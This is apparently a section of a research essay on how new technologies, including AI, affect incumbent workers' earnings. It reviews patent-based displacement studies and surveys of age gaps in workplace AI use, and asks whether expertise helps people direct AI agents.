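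Typists' keyboard skill was as useful on a computer as on a typewriter, but fewer employers needed to pay someone else to type. Hudomiet and Willis describe how bosses learned to type their own letters and one secretary could serve more managers. A skill can therefore become obsolete even if it transfers completely to the new technology. In office and administrative jobs, a 10-point knowledge gap raised the share of older workers leaving the labour force by about 2.4 points a year, roughly twice the figure for all occupations.

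Many male managers born in the 1930s had to learn to type before a personal computer was much use to them, while their secretaries had been typing for decades. If keyboard skill had been the main obstacle, secretaries should have started using computers well before managers did, but computer use grew along identical curves in the two groups.

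## What incumbents lose when a technology changes their work

Figures on computer use show who took up a new tool, but not what happened to the pay of the people whose work it changed. Measuring that requires following individual workers for years, including those who leave the job, and knowing when new technology reached their tasks. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues do this in *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023, last revised November 2025), using American workers' earnings records from 1978 to 2016.

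Kogan and colleagues find that labour-saving technology lowers incumbents' earnings at every age. Labour-augmenting technology raises employment and newcomers' pay, but it also lowers incumbents' earnings, mostly among older and better-paid workers. The researchers interpret this second loss as skill displacement, in which incumbents earn less because they lack the skills the new technology requires.

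### Matching patents to tasks

The measure starts from a government dictionary of occupations, which uses about 90,000 sentences to describe what workers do. Kogan and colleagues had GPT-4, an AI language model, classify the tasks described as routine, meaning a worker can do them by following explicit rules, or non-routine. It labelled 62 percent as routine, 15 percent as non-routine and 22 percent as a mixture, which the researchers counted as non-routine. An occupation's share of routine tasks correlates closely (0.81) with an index that economists already used.

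The researchers then picked out breakthrough patents, the top tenth of patents for differing from earlier ones and resembling later ones. Using a method that recognises words with similar meanings, they scored how close each breakthrough is to an occupation's routine tasks and to its non-routine tasks. They set the score to zero for the 80 percent of pairs that were least alike. If θ is the routine share of an occupation's tasks, exposure to labour-saving technology in a given industry and year is

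θ × log(1 + sum of routine-task scores for the industry's new breakthrough patents).

Exposure to labour-augmenting technology is calculated from the non-routine share and the non-routine scores instead. The assumption is that machines can take over routine tasks but only help people with the rest.

One invention can therefore have opposite effects on two occupations. A patented method of copying DNA counts as labour-augmenting for biochemists and labour-saving for laboratory technicians. A spelling and grammar checker counts as both for typists. In slides for the paper, Kogan and colleagues cite Amazon's patent on one-click buying, which is closest to the routine tasks of order clerks. After a surge of such patents in the 1990s, order clerks' hourly wages fell by about 20 percent relative to other clerks'.

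### Comparing workers in the same occupation and the same industry

The earnings records come from the Social Security Administration, and each worker's occupation comes from a household survey. The main analysis uses about 1.2 million yearly observations of people aged 25 to 55. Because the records follow people when they change jobs, an order clerk who is laid off and takes lower-paid work in a shop stays in the data as someone whose old job was exposed to the technology.

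Suppose retailers patent new ordering systems in a year when wholesalers patent none. In effect, the researchers check whether order clerks in retailing then do worse than order clerks in wholesaling, after adjusting for how other workers in the two industries fare. This removes the effect of anything that affects all order clerks that year, or everyone in retailing. The researchers also adjust for differences in age, pay and recent pay growth.

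The table shows the percentage change in earnings associated with moving from the median to the 90th percentile of exposure. For incumbents, it compares average earnings over the next five years with those over the previous three. For new entrants, it compares later earnings with what similar incumbents earned before the technology arrived.

| | Labour-saving | Labour-augmenting |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in the occupation and industry, over ten years | −3.9 | +8.3 |
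| Average earnings there, over ten years | −0.7 | +0.8, not statistically significant |
| Incumbents' earnings, over five years | −2.1 | −1.3 |
| New entrants' earnings, over five years | +0.3, not statistically significant | +4.1 |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The losses for incumbents in its text are slightly larger. For comparison, average five-year earnings growth fell by 5.2 percentage points from peak to trough in the Great Recession.

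The employment figures support the labels, since employers hired fewer people where technology matched routine tasks and more where it matched non-routine ones. Average pay, however, is a poor guide to what happens to individuals. Where labour-augmenting technology arrived, average earnings hardly changed because newcomers did well while existing workers fell behind.

### Which incumbents lose

| Incumbents | Labour-saving | Labour-augmenting |
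|---|---|---|
| Aged 25–35 | −2.2 | 0.0 |
| Aged 35–45 | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| Aged 45–55 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Lowest-paid quarter in their occupation and industry | −2.1 | −0.9 |
| 75th to 95th percentile | −2.3 | −2.0 |
| Top 5 percent | −2.6 | −4.6 |

The youngest incumbents lose nothing on average from labour-augmenting technology, while the best-paid 5 percent lose nearly twice as much from it as from labour-saving technology. Workers aged 35 to 45 lose almost as much as those aged 45 to 55. This is evidence against a short career horizon as the main cause, because a 40-year-old still has some 25 years to use a new skill. It fits the vintage argument better, since most people have built up considerable skill in their line of work by 40.

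Labour-saving technology causes losses in every age group, but older workers may lose more. Kogan and colleagues describe the losses as largely unrelated to age. However, when they use a second method, designed to rule out reverse causation, the oldest group loses 1.1 points more than the youngest, a statistically significant difference. Two alternative measures of exposure give a similar gap.

Losses from labour-augmenting technology are concentrated in services and in jobs that rely on cognitive skills. Both kinds of technology have almost no effect on workers whose jobs depend mainly on dealing with people. College graduates lose slightly more from labour-augmenting technology than other workers do (1.6 percent against 1.0 percent). This is consistent with Weinberg's finding that computers raised the return to experience only for high-school graduates.

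Most of the loss behind these averages falls on a few people who lose a good job and don't find another like it, rather than being spread across all workers as small pay cuts. Kogan and colleagues count a job loss when someone leaves an employer within five years and has earnings growth in the bottom fifth. This happens to about 18 percent of workers, whose earnings typically fall by around 60 percent. Among the best-paid 5 percent, greater exposure to labour-augmenting technology raises the chance of such a job loss by 3.8 percentage points, which explains almost three quarters of their average loss.

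Young incumbents also face some risk. Exposure to labour-augmenting technology raises the chance that a worker aged 25 to 35 will have three consecutive years without wages by about half a percentage point, compared with an overall average of 3.3 percent. The increase is half as large for workers aged 45 to 55. The records cover only wages, so some of these young people may have gone back to college or become self-employed.

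### Why the gap between entrants and incumbents points to vintage-specific skill

A worker's earnings depend on the price of a unit of skill and on how many units the worker can supply. If labour-augmenting technology had lowered the price, employers would have hired fewer people and newcomers would have earned less. Employment and newcomers' pay both rose, so the price probably went up. If it did, incumbents must have earned less because less of their skill was useful with the new technology.

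Kogan and colleagues build this into their model. If ξ is exposure to labour-augmenting technology, an incumbent's earnings change by approximately

[c − β − ω(s − average s)] × ξ.

Here c is the gain from higher demand for the work, and s is the logarithm of the worker's skill with the old technology. β is the loss for an incumbent of average skill, and ω adds to the loss for those with more skill. The extra loss arises because a new technology sometimes replaces a worker's skill level with one drawn at random from the range in that occupation. A random draw almost always lowers the skill of someone near the top and usually raises the skill of someone near the bottom.

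The estimates of β (0.040) and ω (0.011) imply the following percentage changes for the same increase in exposure as before.

| | Gain from demand | Average skill loss | Extra loss for high skill | Total in the model | Total in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New entrant | +4.5 | 0 | 0 | +4.5 | +4.1 |
| Average incumbent | +4.5 | −5.8 | 0 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Incumbent in the top 5 percent | +4.5 | −5.8 | −1.7 | −3.0 | −4.6 |

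The researchers chose the parameters to fit the figures in the first two rows, so the close match there isn't independent evidence. Even so, the model accounts for only about two thirds of the loss at the top. It also assumes that entrants bring exactly enough new skill to replace what incumbents lose.

The entrants in the data are not all young. The study matched each one with incumbents of the same sex and education who were within two years of the same age. A 50-year-old entrant and a 50-year-old incumbent are the same age and about equally far from retirement, so neither a short career horizon nor slower learning with age easily explains why the entrant gains and the incumbent loses. This is close to the comparison of newcomers and long-serving workers that would separate the effect of old skills from that of age in the case of computers.

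Comparing entrants with incumbents is still an imperfect test. People usually change industry because someone offers them good pay, and those who get such offers may be unusually adaptable or may already know the new technology. Entrants also need only be new to the industry, so some had probably done the same job elsewhere. Kogan and colleagues urge caution for similar reasons and put more weight on differences among incumbents, who did not choose to enter after the technology arrived.

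### Patents, adoption and exceptional years

A patent shows that a firm invented something but doesn't show whether anyone uses it. The firm may have introduced the technology before the patent was issued, or customers may take years to buy it. The main measure also assigns each patent to the industry of the firm that owns it, even though a software company's product may mostly change work in banks. Kogan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct data on adoption.

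In one check, information-technology patents, which make up over 80 percent of the breakthroughs, are spread across the industries that buy from the inventor's industry. The average loss for incumbents from labour-augmenting technology is then 1.1 percent and no longer statistically significant, but the difference between the oldest and youngest groups grows from 1.7 points to 2.1. The patents also seem to lead to real changes in production. Where an industry's exposure is one standard deviation higher, its productivity, measured by labour cost per unit of output, improves by about 6 percent more over five years. The study does not identify which workers used the technology, so the results cannot be used to distinguish workers who tried the new system and struggled from those who never got the chance to use it.

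Some of the best-paid workers are at the top because of one exceptional year, and they would earn less afterwards whatever happened to technology. This regression to the mean can't explain the result by itself, because the researchers compare highly paid workers in more exposed jobs with highly paid workers in less exposed ones. The loss at the top is still 4.4 percent when they rank people by two years of pay, and 4.0 percent when they leave out recent hires. It also remains when they account for high-paying firms and union membership. If lucky years explained the result, labour-saving technology should show the same pattern, but the best-paid workers lose only slightly more from it than the worst-paid.

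Regression to the mean could still matter if pay depends more on luck in innovative industries. For instance, a bonus after a successful product launch would push some people to the top of the pay distribution just as patents were accumulating. The controls for past pay and pay growth reduce this problem but may not remove it.

Inventors might also try to automate jobs in which workers have become expensive, but Kogan and colleagues find that past wage growth doesn't predict later exposure. They also predict each industry's patents from breakthroughs in other fields of technology 5 to 20 years earlier, which current wages can't have caused. With this method, the average loss from labour-augmenting technology is 1.2 percent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The differences by age and pay remain clear, so the study gives better evidence about which incumbents lose than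 about how much they lose on average.

All these estimates leave out the increase in demand for workers of every kind that may follow when an industry becomes more productive. In a looser comparison across industries, one standard deviation more innovation is associated with 2.5 percent higher earnings over five years for everyone in the industry, before subtracting the direct losses. An incumbent whose skills lose value might therefore still gain overall in a fast-growing industry.

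### Incumbents who were still young

In the American data, older incumbents differ from younger ones in many ways besides skill. The German apprenticeship reform offers a narrower comparison, because the last turners trained only on manual machines and the first trained on computer-controlled ones reached the labour market about 18 months apart. Janssen and Mohrenweiser found that the arrival of the new graduates led to lasting earnings losses even for incumbents who had only recently qualified. People in their early twenties don't learn noticeably more slowly than people 18 months younger, and both groups had four decades of work ahead of them, so the difference between them was the machines they had trained on.

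This is strong evidence that skills can be specific to one vintage of technology. It also weakens the link between vintage and age, because the workers who lost out to newcomers who could also program were themselves young.

Graduates in technical subjects face a gradual version of the same problem. In an early version of their study, Deming and Noray found that the high initial earnings premium for applied technical degrees, such as engineering and computer science, falls by more than half in the first decade of working life. Many graduates also leave technical occupations as they gain experience. Each later class enters the workforce with newer skills.

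The premium can shrink without engineers' pay falling, because graduates in other subjects may start on low pay and catch up as they learn their jobs. But workers who have lost half of their initial advantage by 32 are much too young for approaching retirement to explain the decline. Kogan and colleagues cite a similar finding by Hombert and Matray (2021), that French workers who started out in information technology during the 1990s internet boom later suffered large declines in wages relative to other sectors. Learning the newest technology at the start of a career therefore gives no lasting protection.

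Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced telephone operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the American telephone network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that switched at different times. The change eliminated most operator jobs, which were held mainly by young women. Later cohorts of young women were as likely to work as before, because clerical and service jobs grew. But ten years after the change, women who had already been operators were more likely than comparable women to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work.

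Being young helped women who had not yet become operators, since they could choose another occupation from the start. It helped those already working as operators much less. Their losses can be explained without the vintage argument. Once switches do the operators' work, few telephone exchanges still need them, so an operator who loses her job can lose pay even if her skills would be just as useful in another exchange.

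New entrants don't always fare better than incumbents. In one of the European studies that Kogan and colleagues review, Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that industrial robots raised incumbents' earnings and harmed new entrants. Two other studies found losses for production workers, especially older ones. Kogan and colleagues suggest that differences between American and European labour markets may explain these results. For example, an employer that can't easily dismiss its existing staff may hire fewer young people instead.

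### A projection for AI

In their slides, Kogan and colleagues use the model to estimate how AI would change incumbents' earnings over five years. They used GPT-4 to identify which tasks AI could take over, which it could help with, and where it would be easy to introduce. They then applied their estimates from earlier technologies, assuming that all industries adopt AI at the same rate. The table gives the results, in percent, overall and for some occupations.

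| | Automation | Complementarity | Skill displacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | −2.7 | +5.0 | −6.2 | −4.0 |
| Office and administrative | −6.9 | +6.8 | −8.6 | −8.7 |
| Transportation | −5.6 | +5.1 | −6.4 | −6.9 |
| Production | −5.5 | +3.4 | −4.3 | −6.3 |
| Sales | −3.8 | +8.1 | −10.2 | −5.9 |
| Computer and mathematical | −2.0 | +5.8 | −7.3 | −3.5 |
| Legal | −0.8 | +3.3 | −4.1 | −1.6 |

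Skill displacement is the largest of the three effects overall. Without it, the total would be a gain of 2.2 percent, roughly what the model implies for a newcomer who already has the right skills.

But the size of this effect comes from past technologies, not from observations of AI. In every occupation, the loss from skill displacement is about 1.26 times the gain from complementarity, because the model multiplies the same exposure by two fixed numbers. The result therefore depends on the assumption that AI destroys as much skill, relative to its benefits, as earlier breakthroughs did. The loss could be much smaller if people can direct AI in ordinary language and judge its work with knowledge they already have. If displacement were half as large, the total would be −0.9 percent instead of −4.0 percent.

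The projection also comes from an older version of the research. The abstract of the original 2023 working paper by Kogan and colleagues mentions a prediction for AI, but the November 2025 revision does not include one. The slides are undated, and their estimates differ from those in the revision (β is 0.052 rather than 0.040). Applying the revised estimates to the slides' AI exposures gives about −2.7 percent from automation, +3.8 from complementarity and −4.8 from skill displacement, or −3.7 in total. The revision therefore has little effect on the overall result.

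More importantly, the slides leave out the benefits of higher productivity across an industry, so −4.0 percent is not a forecast of the change in average pay. The figure is based on GPT-4's ratings of what AI might do in a job, not on wage data collected since ChatGPT's release, and an employer may find AI too expensive or unreliable to use there.

In later work, three of the same researchers reach a different conclusion about which occupations AI will favour. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, measure workers' exposure to technology over almost two centuries and combine it with census data on employment. Over the twentieth century, technology consistently raised demand for occupations with higher pay, more education and a larger share of women. Their model predicts that AI will reverse all three trends.

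According to *Technological Advance and Labor Demand*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, demand for middle-skill occupations is predicted to rise by 0.29 to 0.85 percentage points a year relative to different types of white-collar work, and demand for male-dominated occupations by 0.53 points a year. The baseline prediction assumes that AI mainly replaces people in cognitive tasks that take less than five years of specific training to learn.

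These figures concern demand for occupations, not what incumbents within an occupation would gain or lose. They are still hard to reconcile with the slides, which project that automation and complementarity together would lower earnings by 2 percent in production work and raise them by about 6 percent in business and financial jobs. The two projections differ mainly in which tasks they assume AI will take over.

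## Whether younger workers use AI more

In most surveys, younger workers use AI at work more than older ones do, but the gap varies widely. Among professionals in 30 countries in 2025, the gap between the youngest and oldest groups was 30 percentage points. Among American office workers in June 2026, the youngest group used AI slightly less than any other age group.

### Having access, using AI and wanting to learn

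Access to AI tools, frequency of use, the range of tasks they are used for, and interest in getting better at using them can each vary with age in a different way. A worker may have access to a tool but never open it, use one every day for a single task, or use one for most tasks without wanting to get better at it.

Many people with access don't use AI. TechInformed reports on a Federal Reserve staff note that compares American surveys. About 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, but only about 41 percent of workers used generative AI (which produces text, code or images) for work in November 2025.

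Occasional users also outnumber regular ones. In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danes in 11 occupations about a year after ChatGPT's release. More than half had used it at some point, and 41 percent had used it for work. Only 29 percent had used it for work in the previous two weeks, and 16 percent for a core task of their job.

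Estimates of AI use also depend on how the question is worded. *From Exposure to Adoption* uses a 2024 survey in which interviewers asked European workers about AI that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", giving ChatGPT as an example. Twelve percent said they used it. In a telephone survey of EU workers around the same time, 30 percent said they used "AI-powered tools".

### Age and experience in Denmark

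The Danish survey is especially useful because Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers of about 18,000 workers to government registers, which showed each worker's age and years of experience in their occupation. The table shows how many percentage points less likely workers were to have used ChatGPT for work for each extra ten years of age or experience.

| | Ten years older | Ten years more experience |
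|---|---|---|
| Same occupation, one characteristic at a time | 7.0 | 13.6 |
| Same occupation, allowing for the other characteristic and for earnings, wealth and sex | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Also in the same workplace with similar tasks | 4.8 | 2.9 |

According to the second row, a 40-year-old accountant with 20 years in the occupation was about 9 percentage points less likely to have used ChatGPT for work than a 40-year-old accountant with five. Because the two belong to the same birth cohort and are about equally far from retirement, this is some of the most direct evidence that experience itself is associated with lower use of AI. But if they worked in the same office on similar tasks, the difference would be about 4 points, and that estimate is only just statistically significant. As with computers, people who enter an occupation late may also be unusually adaptable, which could explain part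 of the difference.

About twice as many workers thought ChatGPT saved less time for experts as thought it saved more, which fits the vintage argument. But expected savings had little to do with who used it. Even among workers who believed ChatGPT could halve the time a task took, only about 23 percent planned to use it for that task in the next two weeks. Humlum and Vestergaard told a random group about experts' estimates of the time savings, and this didn't change how much the group used ChatGPT. The main obstacles workers reported were employers' restrictions and a need for training.

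Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work, about the same gap as that associated with a 23-year difference in age.

### American surveys since 2024

For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) began surveying a nationally representative sample of Americans about AI use in August 2024. By late that year, 23 percent of employed people had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and 9 percent used it every working day. VentureBeat quotes the paper's conclusion that use was more common among "younger, more educated, and higher-income workers". Forty percent of workers with a degree used AI on the job, compared with 20 percent of those without one.

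According to *From Exposure to Adoption*, the share of American workers using generative AI on the job rose from 26 percent in late 2024 to 43 percent in early 2026. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, the official series from this survey, runs to the second quarter of 2026. It combines all employed adults aged 18 to 64, so it can't show whether older workers are catching up.

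In the latest survey waves, age is a weak predictor of how an individual worker uses AI. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers between August 2025 and May 2026 which of their main tasks they used AI for, then calculated how much of the variation in the answers age and other factors could explain.

| Facts taken into account | Share of variation explained |
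|---|---|
| The task | 11.2 percent |
| The task and the worker's age, sex, race and education | 12.7 percent |
| The task and who the worker is | 44.0 percent |

Age, sex, race and education explain little of why some people use AI for many of their tasks and others for hardly any. The American results are still compatible with an age gap of about 10 percentage points. If 50 percent of the younger half of the workforce used AI for a task and 40 percent of the older half did, age would explain only about 1 percent of the variation, because most of the differences would be among people of similar age. Age is therefore a poor way to guess whether a particular colleague uses AI.

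### Two surveys that disagree

The 30-point gap comes from *Bridging the Generational AI Gap* (Jolles and Lordan), a London School of Economics (LSE) report based on a 2025 survey of 2,794 professionals. The flat pattern comes from a survey of more than 1,800 American white-collar workers by Seramount, a talent services firm, described in *Only 18% of Gen Z workers want to build AI skills* (Lin, 2026). Generation Z means people aged up to 28 in the LSE survey and up to 29 in the Seramount survey. In the LSE survey, millennials were 29 to 44, Generation X 45 to 60 and baby boomers 61 to 79. All figures are percentages.

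| | Generation Z | Millennials | Generation X | Baby boomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI in their job (LSE, 2025) | 82 | 73 | 60 | 52 |
| Use AI in their job (Seramount, June 2026) | 58 | 63 | 67 | 60 |
| Share of daily tasks for which users rely on AI (LSE) | 39 | 31 | 25 | 29 |
| Users who are motivated to learn and use AI (LSE) | 52 | 49 | 41 | 40 |
| Workers who want to develop or improve AI skills (Seramount) | 18 | 36 | 46 | 43 |

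Chance can't explain the disagreement. If 250 of Seramount's respondents were under 30, the figure for that group could easily be off by 6 points. That is enough to make the differences within the survey uncertain, but too little to explain a 30-point gap.

Seramount surveyed only white-collar employees of American companies with at least 500 employees. This leaves out older people whose work offers little use for AI and people at small firms that haven't bought it. The LSE survey covered many countries, and 28 percent of the professionals in it worked for organisations with fewer than 250 employees.

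The young people in the LSE survey were also unusual. Two thirds of all its respondents were managers, and 47 percent of Generation Z worked on building, selling or promoting AI, or training people in it, compared with 31 percent of baby boomers. But these AI jobs don't account for the gap in AI use. Even if everyone in them used AI, about 66 percent of the remaining Generation Z respondents did, compared with about 30 percent of the remaining baby boomers.

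The LSE question was broad enough to include using AI to manage "time and personal well-being at work", so an employee who had asked a chatbot how to cope with a difficult manager could answer yes. This may have raised the figures for all ages, especially for the young if they use AI more often for advice.

Other recent studies still show use declining with age, so the dates are of limited help. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) finds that use at work in South Korea is highest among people in their twenties and thirties and falls steadily after that. The figures cover use for work in the past week, so the pattern doesn't just reflect who has tried AI. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), from November, reports use by 84 percent of public employees under 30 and 66 percent of those over 60 in a multi-country survey. Its respondents came from Prolific,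 a website where people take surveys for pay. People over 60 who sign up are probably more comfortable with technology than others their age, so the true gap may be wider.

Official European figures also show that young people use AI more, though these figures include use outside work. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) cites data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, showing that 64 percent of people aged 16 to 24 used generative AI in 2025, compared with 32.7 percent of the population. Many people in that age group are students who use it for coursework.

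Seramount's result probably applies mainly to workers at large American employers. The survey used a panel that the research organisation NORC recruits by random sampling, which is more reliable than a paid survey website, so there is little reason to dismiss the result. But it doesn't outweigh the Danish, Korean and public-sector evidence about workers elsewhere.

### Whether a closing gap would fit vintage-specific skill

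These two surveys covered different people, so they don't show that the age gap closed between 2025 and 2026. But the gap may well be closing in firms that give AI to everyone, and it matters whether a closing gap would count against the vintage argument.

If the age gap in AI use closed within two or three years, it would be much shorter-lived than the gap in computer use, which lasted from the 1980s to the mid-2010s among American college graduates. If a career lasts 40 years, only about one worker in twenty retires in two years, so such a rapid change would have to come from older workers taking up AI rather than from younger workers replacing them.

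Young people could easily produce this pattern by experimenting early. Humlum and Vestergaard attribute ChatGPT's rapid spread partly to people who started using it without waiting for their firms. Curious people with few settled habits could try it first, and others could follow when they saw that it worked. In the LSE survey, 31 percent of non-users said that, among examples set by others, seeing colleagues use AI successfully would most encourage them to start.

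Yet under the vintage argument, the gap can also close quickly if the technology improves enough. In the first example from Jovanovic and Nyarko's model, the expert turned down a technology that was 20 percent better. If it were 30 percent better, with everything else unchanged, the expert would produce 0.88 by switching instead of 0.85 by staying, and would switch at once. Because AI systems have improved greatly since the Danish survey, many experts who sensibly ignored ChatGPT in 2023 may now have an equally good reason to use its successors.

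A better test, as with computers, is to compare people of the same age with different amounts of experience. If younger workers take up AI faster only because they are quicker to experiment, 45-year-olds with five years in an occupation should take it up as fast as those with twenty. In the Danish survey, age and experience each still made a difference among colleagues with similar tasks, and age mattered more. Repeating the survey now would show whether either effect has faded.

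Even if older workers become as likely as younger ones to use AI, they may still use it for fewer tasks. Bick and colleagues suggest that people make the effort to learn what AI can do once, and then find it easier to use for other tasks. Among current users, those who had already been using it six months earlier used it for 0.43 more tasks than otherwise similar recent adopters, out of an average of 4.7 tasks that workers performed. Some of this difference may be because enthusiasts started first. To reduce that problem, Bick and colleagues also looked at workers whose jobs include tasks for which other people often use AI. These workers were more likely to use it for their remaining tasks too.

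### Who gets the tools and the training

Employers can create an age gap in AI use by deciding who receives training. In the LSE survey, 45 percent of Generation Z had received AI training in the past year, compared with 25 percent of baby boomers. Younger people had received more training among both managers and non-managers, so the difference wasn't due to rank.

| | Generation Z | Baby boomers | Gap |
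|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI, with recent training | 96 percent | 87 percent | 9 points |
| Use AI, without recent training | 70 percent | 40 percent | 30 points |

If baby boomers had been trained as often as Generation Z, and the shares of trained and untrained boomers who use AI had stayed the same, about 61 percent of boomers would have used AI instead of 52 percent. Unequal training would then account for almost a third of the gap between the two generations. Training everyone would shrink the gap much further if training causes people to use AI, but Jolles and Lordan acknowledge that people who already use AI may be the ones who seek training.

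In a late 2025 survey of 1,019 American employers by AARP, an organisation for older Americans, 97 percent said they took steps to make AI training accessible to employees of all ages. An employer can truthfully say this even if few older employees attend the training.

AI use often rises with seniority. In the public-sector survey, 84 percent of supervisors used AI, compared with 68 percent of other staff. If supervisors are older on average, the gap between younger and older workers of the same rank is wider than the overall age gap. Bick and colleagues found that about 80 percent of American chief executives used generative AI, compared with 8 percent of receptionists, although a common measure of AI exposure predicted 54 percent for receptionists. They suggest that people with more autonomy face fewer barriers. *From Exposure to Adoption*, which uses age only as a control, similarly finds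 that employees with more say in workplace decisions are more likely to use AI when their occupation is suited to it.

This may explain why middle-aged workers sometimes lead, even though the vintage argument alone implies that the youngest should. In McKinsey's *Millennials are gen AI enthusiasts*, 62 percent of American employees aged 35 to 44 reported extensive familiarity with generative AI, compared with 50 percent of those aged 18 to 24 and 26 percent of those aged 55 to 64.

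Junior jobs can suit AI better than senior ones. Kim Lear, a consultant on generational differences quoted in *AI Is Creating a Generational Divide at Work* (Rumage, 2026), argues that people early in their careers do more of the kind of writing AI can help with, while leaders spend more time managing teams and building relationships.

### Fear of being judged and fear of losing a job

Younger workers may also avoid AI for fear of damaging their reputation. In Seramount's survey, 22 percent of Generation Z worried that using AI could make others question their skills, compared with 10 percent of millennials and Generation X and 8 percent of baby boomers. Twenty-seven percent of Generation Z felt comfortable acknowledging that they had used AI for a task, compared with about half of older workers.

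Lin describes experiments that give some support to this fear. In tests with more than 4,400 participants, Jessica Reif and two colleagues found that people rated employees who got help from AI as less competent, less diligent and lazier than those who got other kinds of help. The penalty was no larger for young employees. Reif argues that it could still harm them more, because a senior employee has a record of results that can offset such doubts. If so, young workers hold back because they have too little experience, which is the opposite of the vintage argument.

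The worry probably has a limited effect on use. It is 12 percentage points more common in Generation Z than in Generation X, so even if it stopped everyone who had it from using AI, this difference could lower Generation Z's use by at most 12 points. Without that reduction, 70 percent of Generation Z would use AI, only slightly more than the 67 percent of Generation X who do.

Some young workers may instead use AI and hide it. *Younger workers are hiding AI usage from bosses* (Cawley, 2026) links this to their efforts to keep their jobs. In a survey reported by Euronews (2026), 39 percent of workers of all ages had submitted AI-assisted work without mentioning it. People who hide their use from a manager may still admit it in a confidential survey. Hidden use could fully explain why Generation Z reported less use than Generation X in Seramount's survey only if about one in eight Generation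 Z users denied using AI and no Generation X users did. For Generation Z's true figure to reach the LSE's 82 percent, almost three in ten of its users would have had to deny using AI.

Workers also face pressure to use AI. Lin reports a November 2026 survey by the LSE and the consulting firm Protiviti in which 48 percent of employees worried about being judged for using AI too little and 20 percent worried about being judged for using it. According to SHRM's *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), early-career workers feel this pressure most, with 45 percent reporting it. Some of them may use AI because their employer expects it rather than because it suits their skills.

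Young workers' reluctance to build AI skills is harder to explain, since they have the longest careers in which to benefit. Some may feel they already know enough. Many may see little point in learning more, since only 30 percent of Generation Z in Seramount's survey thought AI made them more efficient, compared with about half of older workers.

Fear of losing work may add to younger workers' dislike of AI. In a survey by the accounting firm KPMG, six in ten Generation Z workers feared that AI could replace their roles within two years. CBS News' *Younger workers are more scared of AI than older employees, survey finds* reports an analysis by the jobs site Glassdoor in which a third of young employees spoke positively about AI's effect on the workplace, compared with 47 percent of Generation X. Glassdoor's economist, Chris Martin, suspects that young employees are less positive because they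 worry about their careers.

Such fear could lead people to avoid AI or to learn it quickly so they don't fall behind, and older workers feel it too. *Concerns and Strategic Responses of Older Workers Navigating Generative AI* (Nayak, Gautam and Varanasi, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 Indian professionals, averaging 57 years old, who had taken or were seeking work after their main careers. They worried about their skills losing relevance and about having to compete with younger workers. Many responded by using AI selectively, relying on their experience to decide which parts of their work to give it.

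## Whether earlier experience helps or hinders work with AI

The Indian professionals who used AI selectively relied on judgement they had developed long before AI existed. Whether such judgement is enough bears on two premises of the argument about younger workers: that AI is a new vintage for the tasks in question (premise 4), and that no advantage of experience outweighs the loss of old skills (premise 5). People who understand the subject succeed more often when directing AI agents, which carry out work in many steps. This counts against premise 5. In most trials of simpler AI assistants, however, novices gained more than experts, probably because the assistants gave them knowledge the experts already had.

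### What people need to know to work with AI

A lawyer who drafts contracts with AI has to give the system the right documents and instructions, judge whether its drafts are sound, and decide which parts of the work to do without it. Operating the system is new to everyone. Judging a draft draws mostly on older expertise, since lawyers have always checked one another's work. Dividing the work takes both older expertise, to know what the contract needs, and new knowledge of what the current system does badly.

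The largest body of evidence on these skills comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs programs, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it.

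Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript. The rating applies to the specific task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a program must apply to the accounts and notice the case it gets wrong.

| Percentage of sessions | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
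|---|---|---|
| Success, with hard evidence such as passing tests | 15 | 28–33 |
| At least partial success | 77 | 91–92 |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60 | 80–81 |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19 | 5–7 |

These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value. Most of the benefit comes from a working knowledge of the subject, and deep expertise adds only a little more.

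A background in programming mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, hard evidence showed success 34 percent of the time for people in software occupations and 29 percent for everyone else. So premise 4 seems true of part of a programmer's skill. Writing code by hand has lost value, much as feeding the tool by hand did for the turner, but knowing what a program must do has kept its value.

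A weakness of this evidence is that the expertise rating and the outcome come from the same transcript. One sign of low expertise is that Claude corrects the user more often than the user corrects Claude. If a session goes badly for some other reason, the user may look like a novice, which would make expertise seem more useful than it is.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a small study, 20 professionals thought aloud while analysing data with an agent. Experts broke plans into steps, steered the agent and questioned its output, while novices pasted and accepted what came back. Expertise had more effect on whether the result was valid and whether the worker could defend it than on whether it looked complete. Trials that score only how finished the work looks will therefore understate the value of experience.

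Heavy users of AI can't check everything it produces. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even non-technical employees there would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. Experience can help people choose what to check first. A lawyer, for example, may know which clauses usually cause disputes. Anthropic's hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical expertise, though few employers use AI as heavily.

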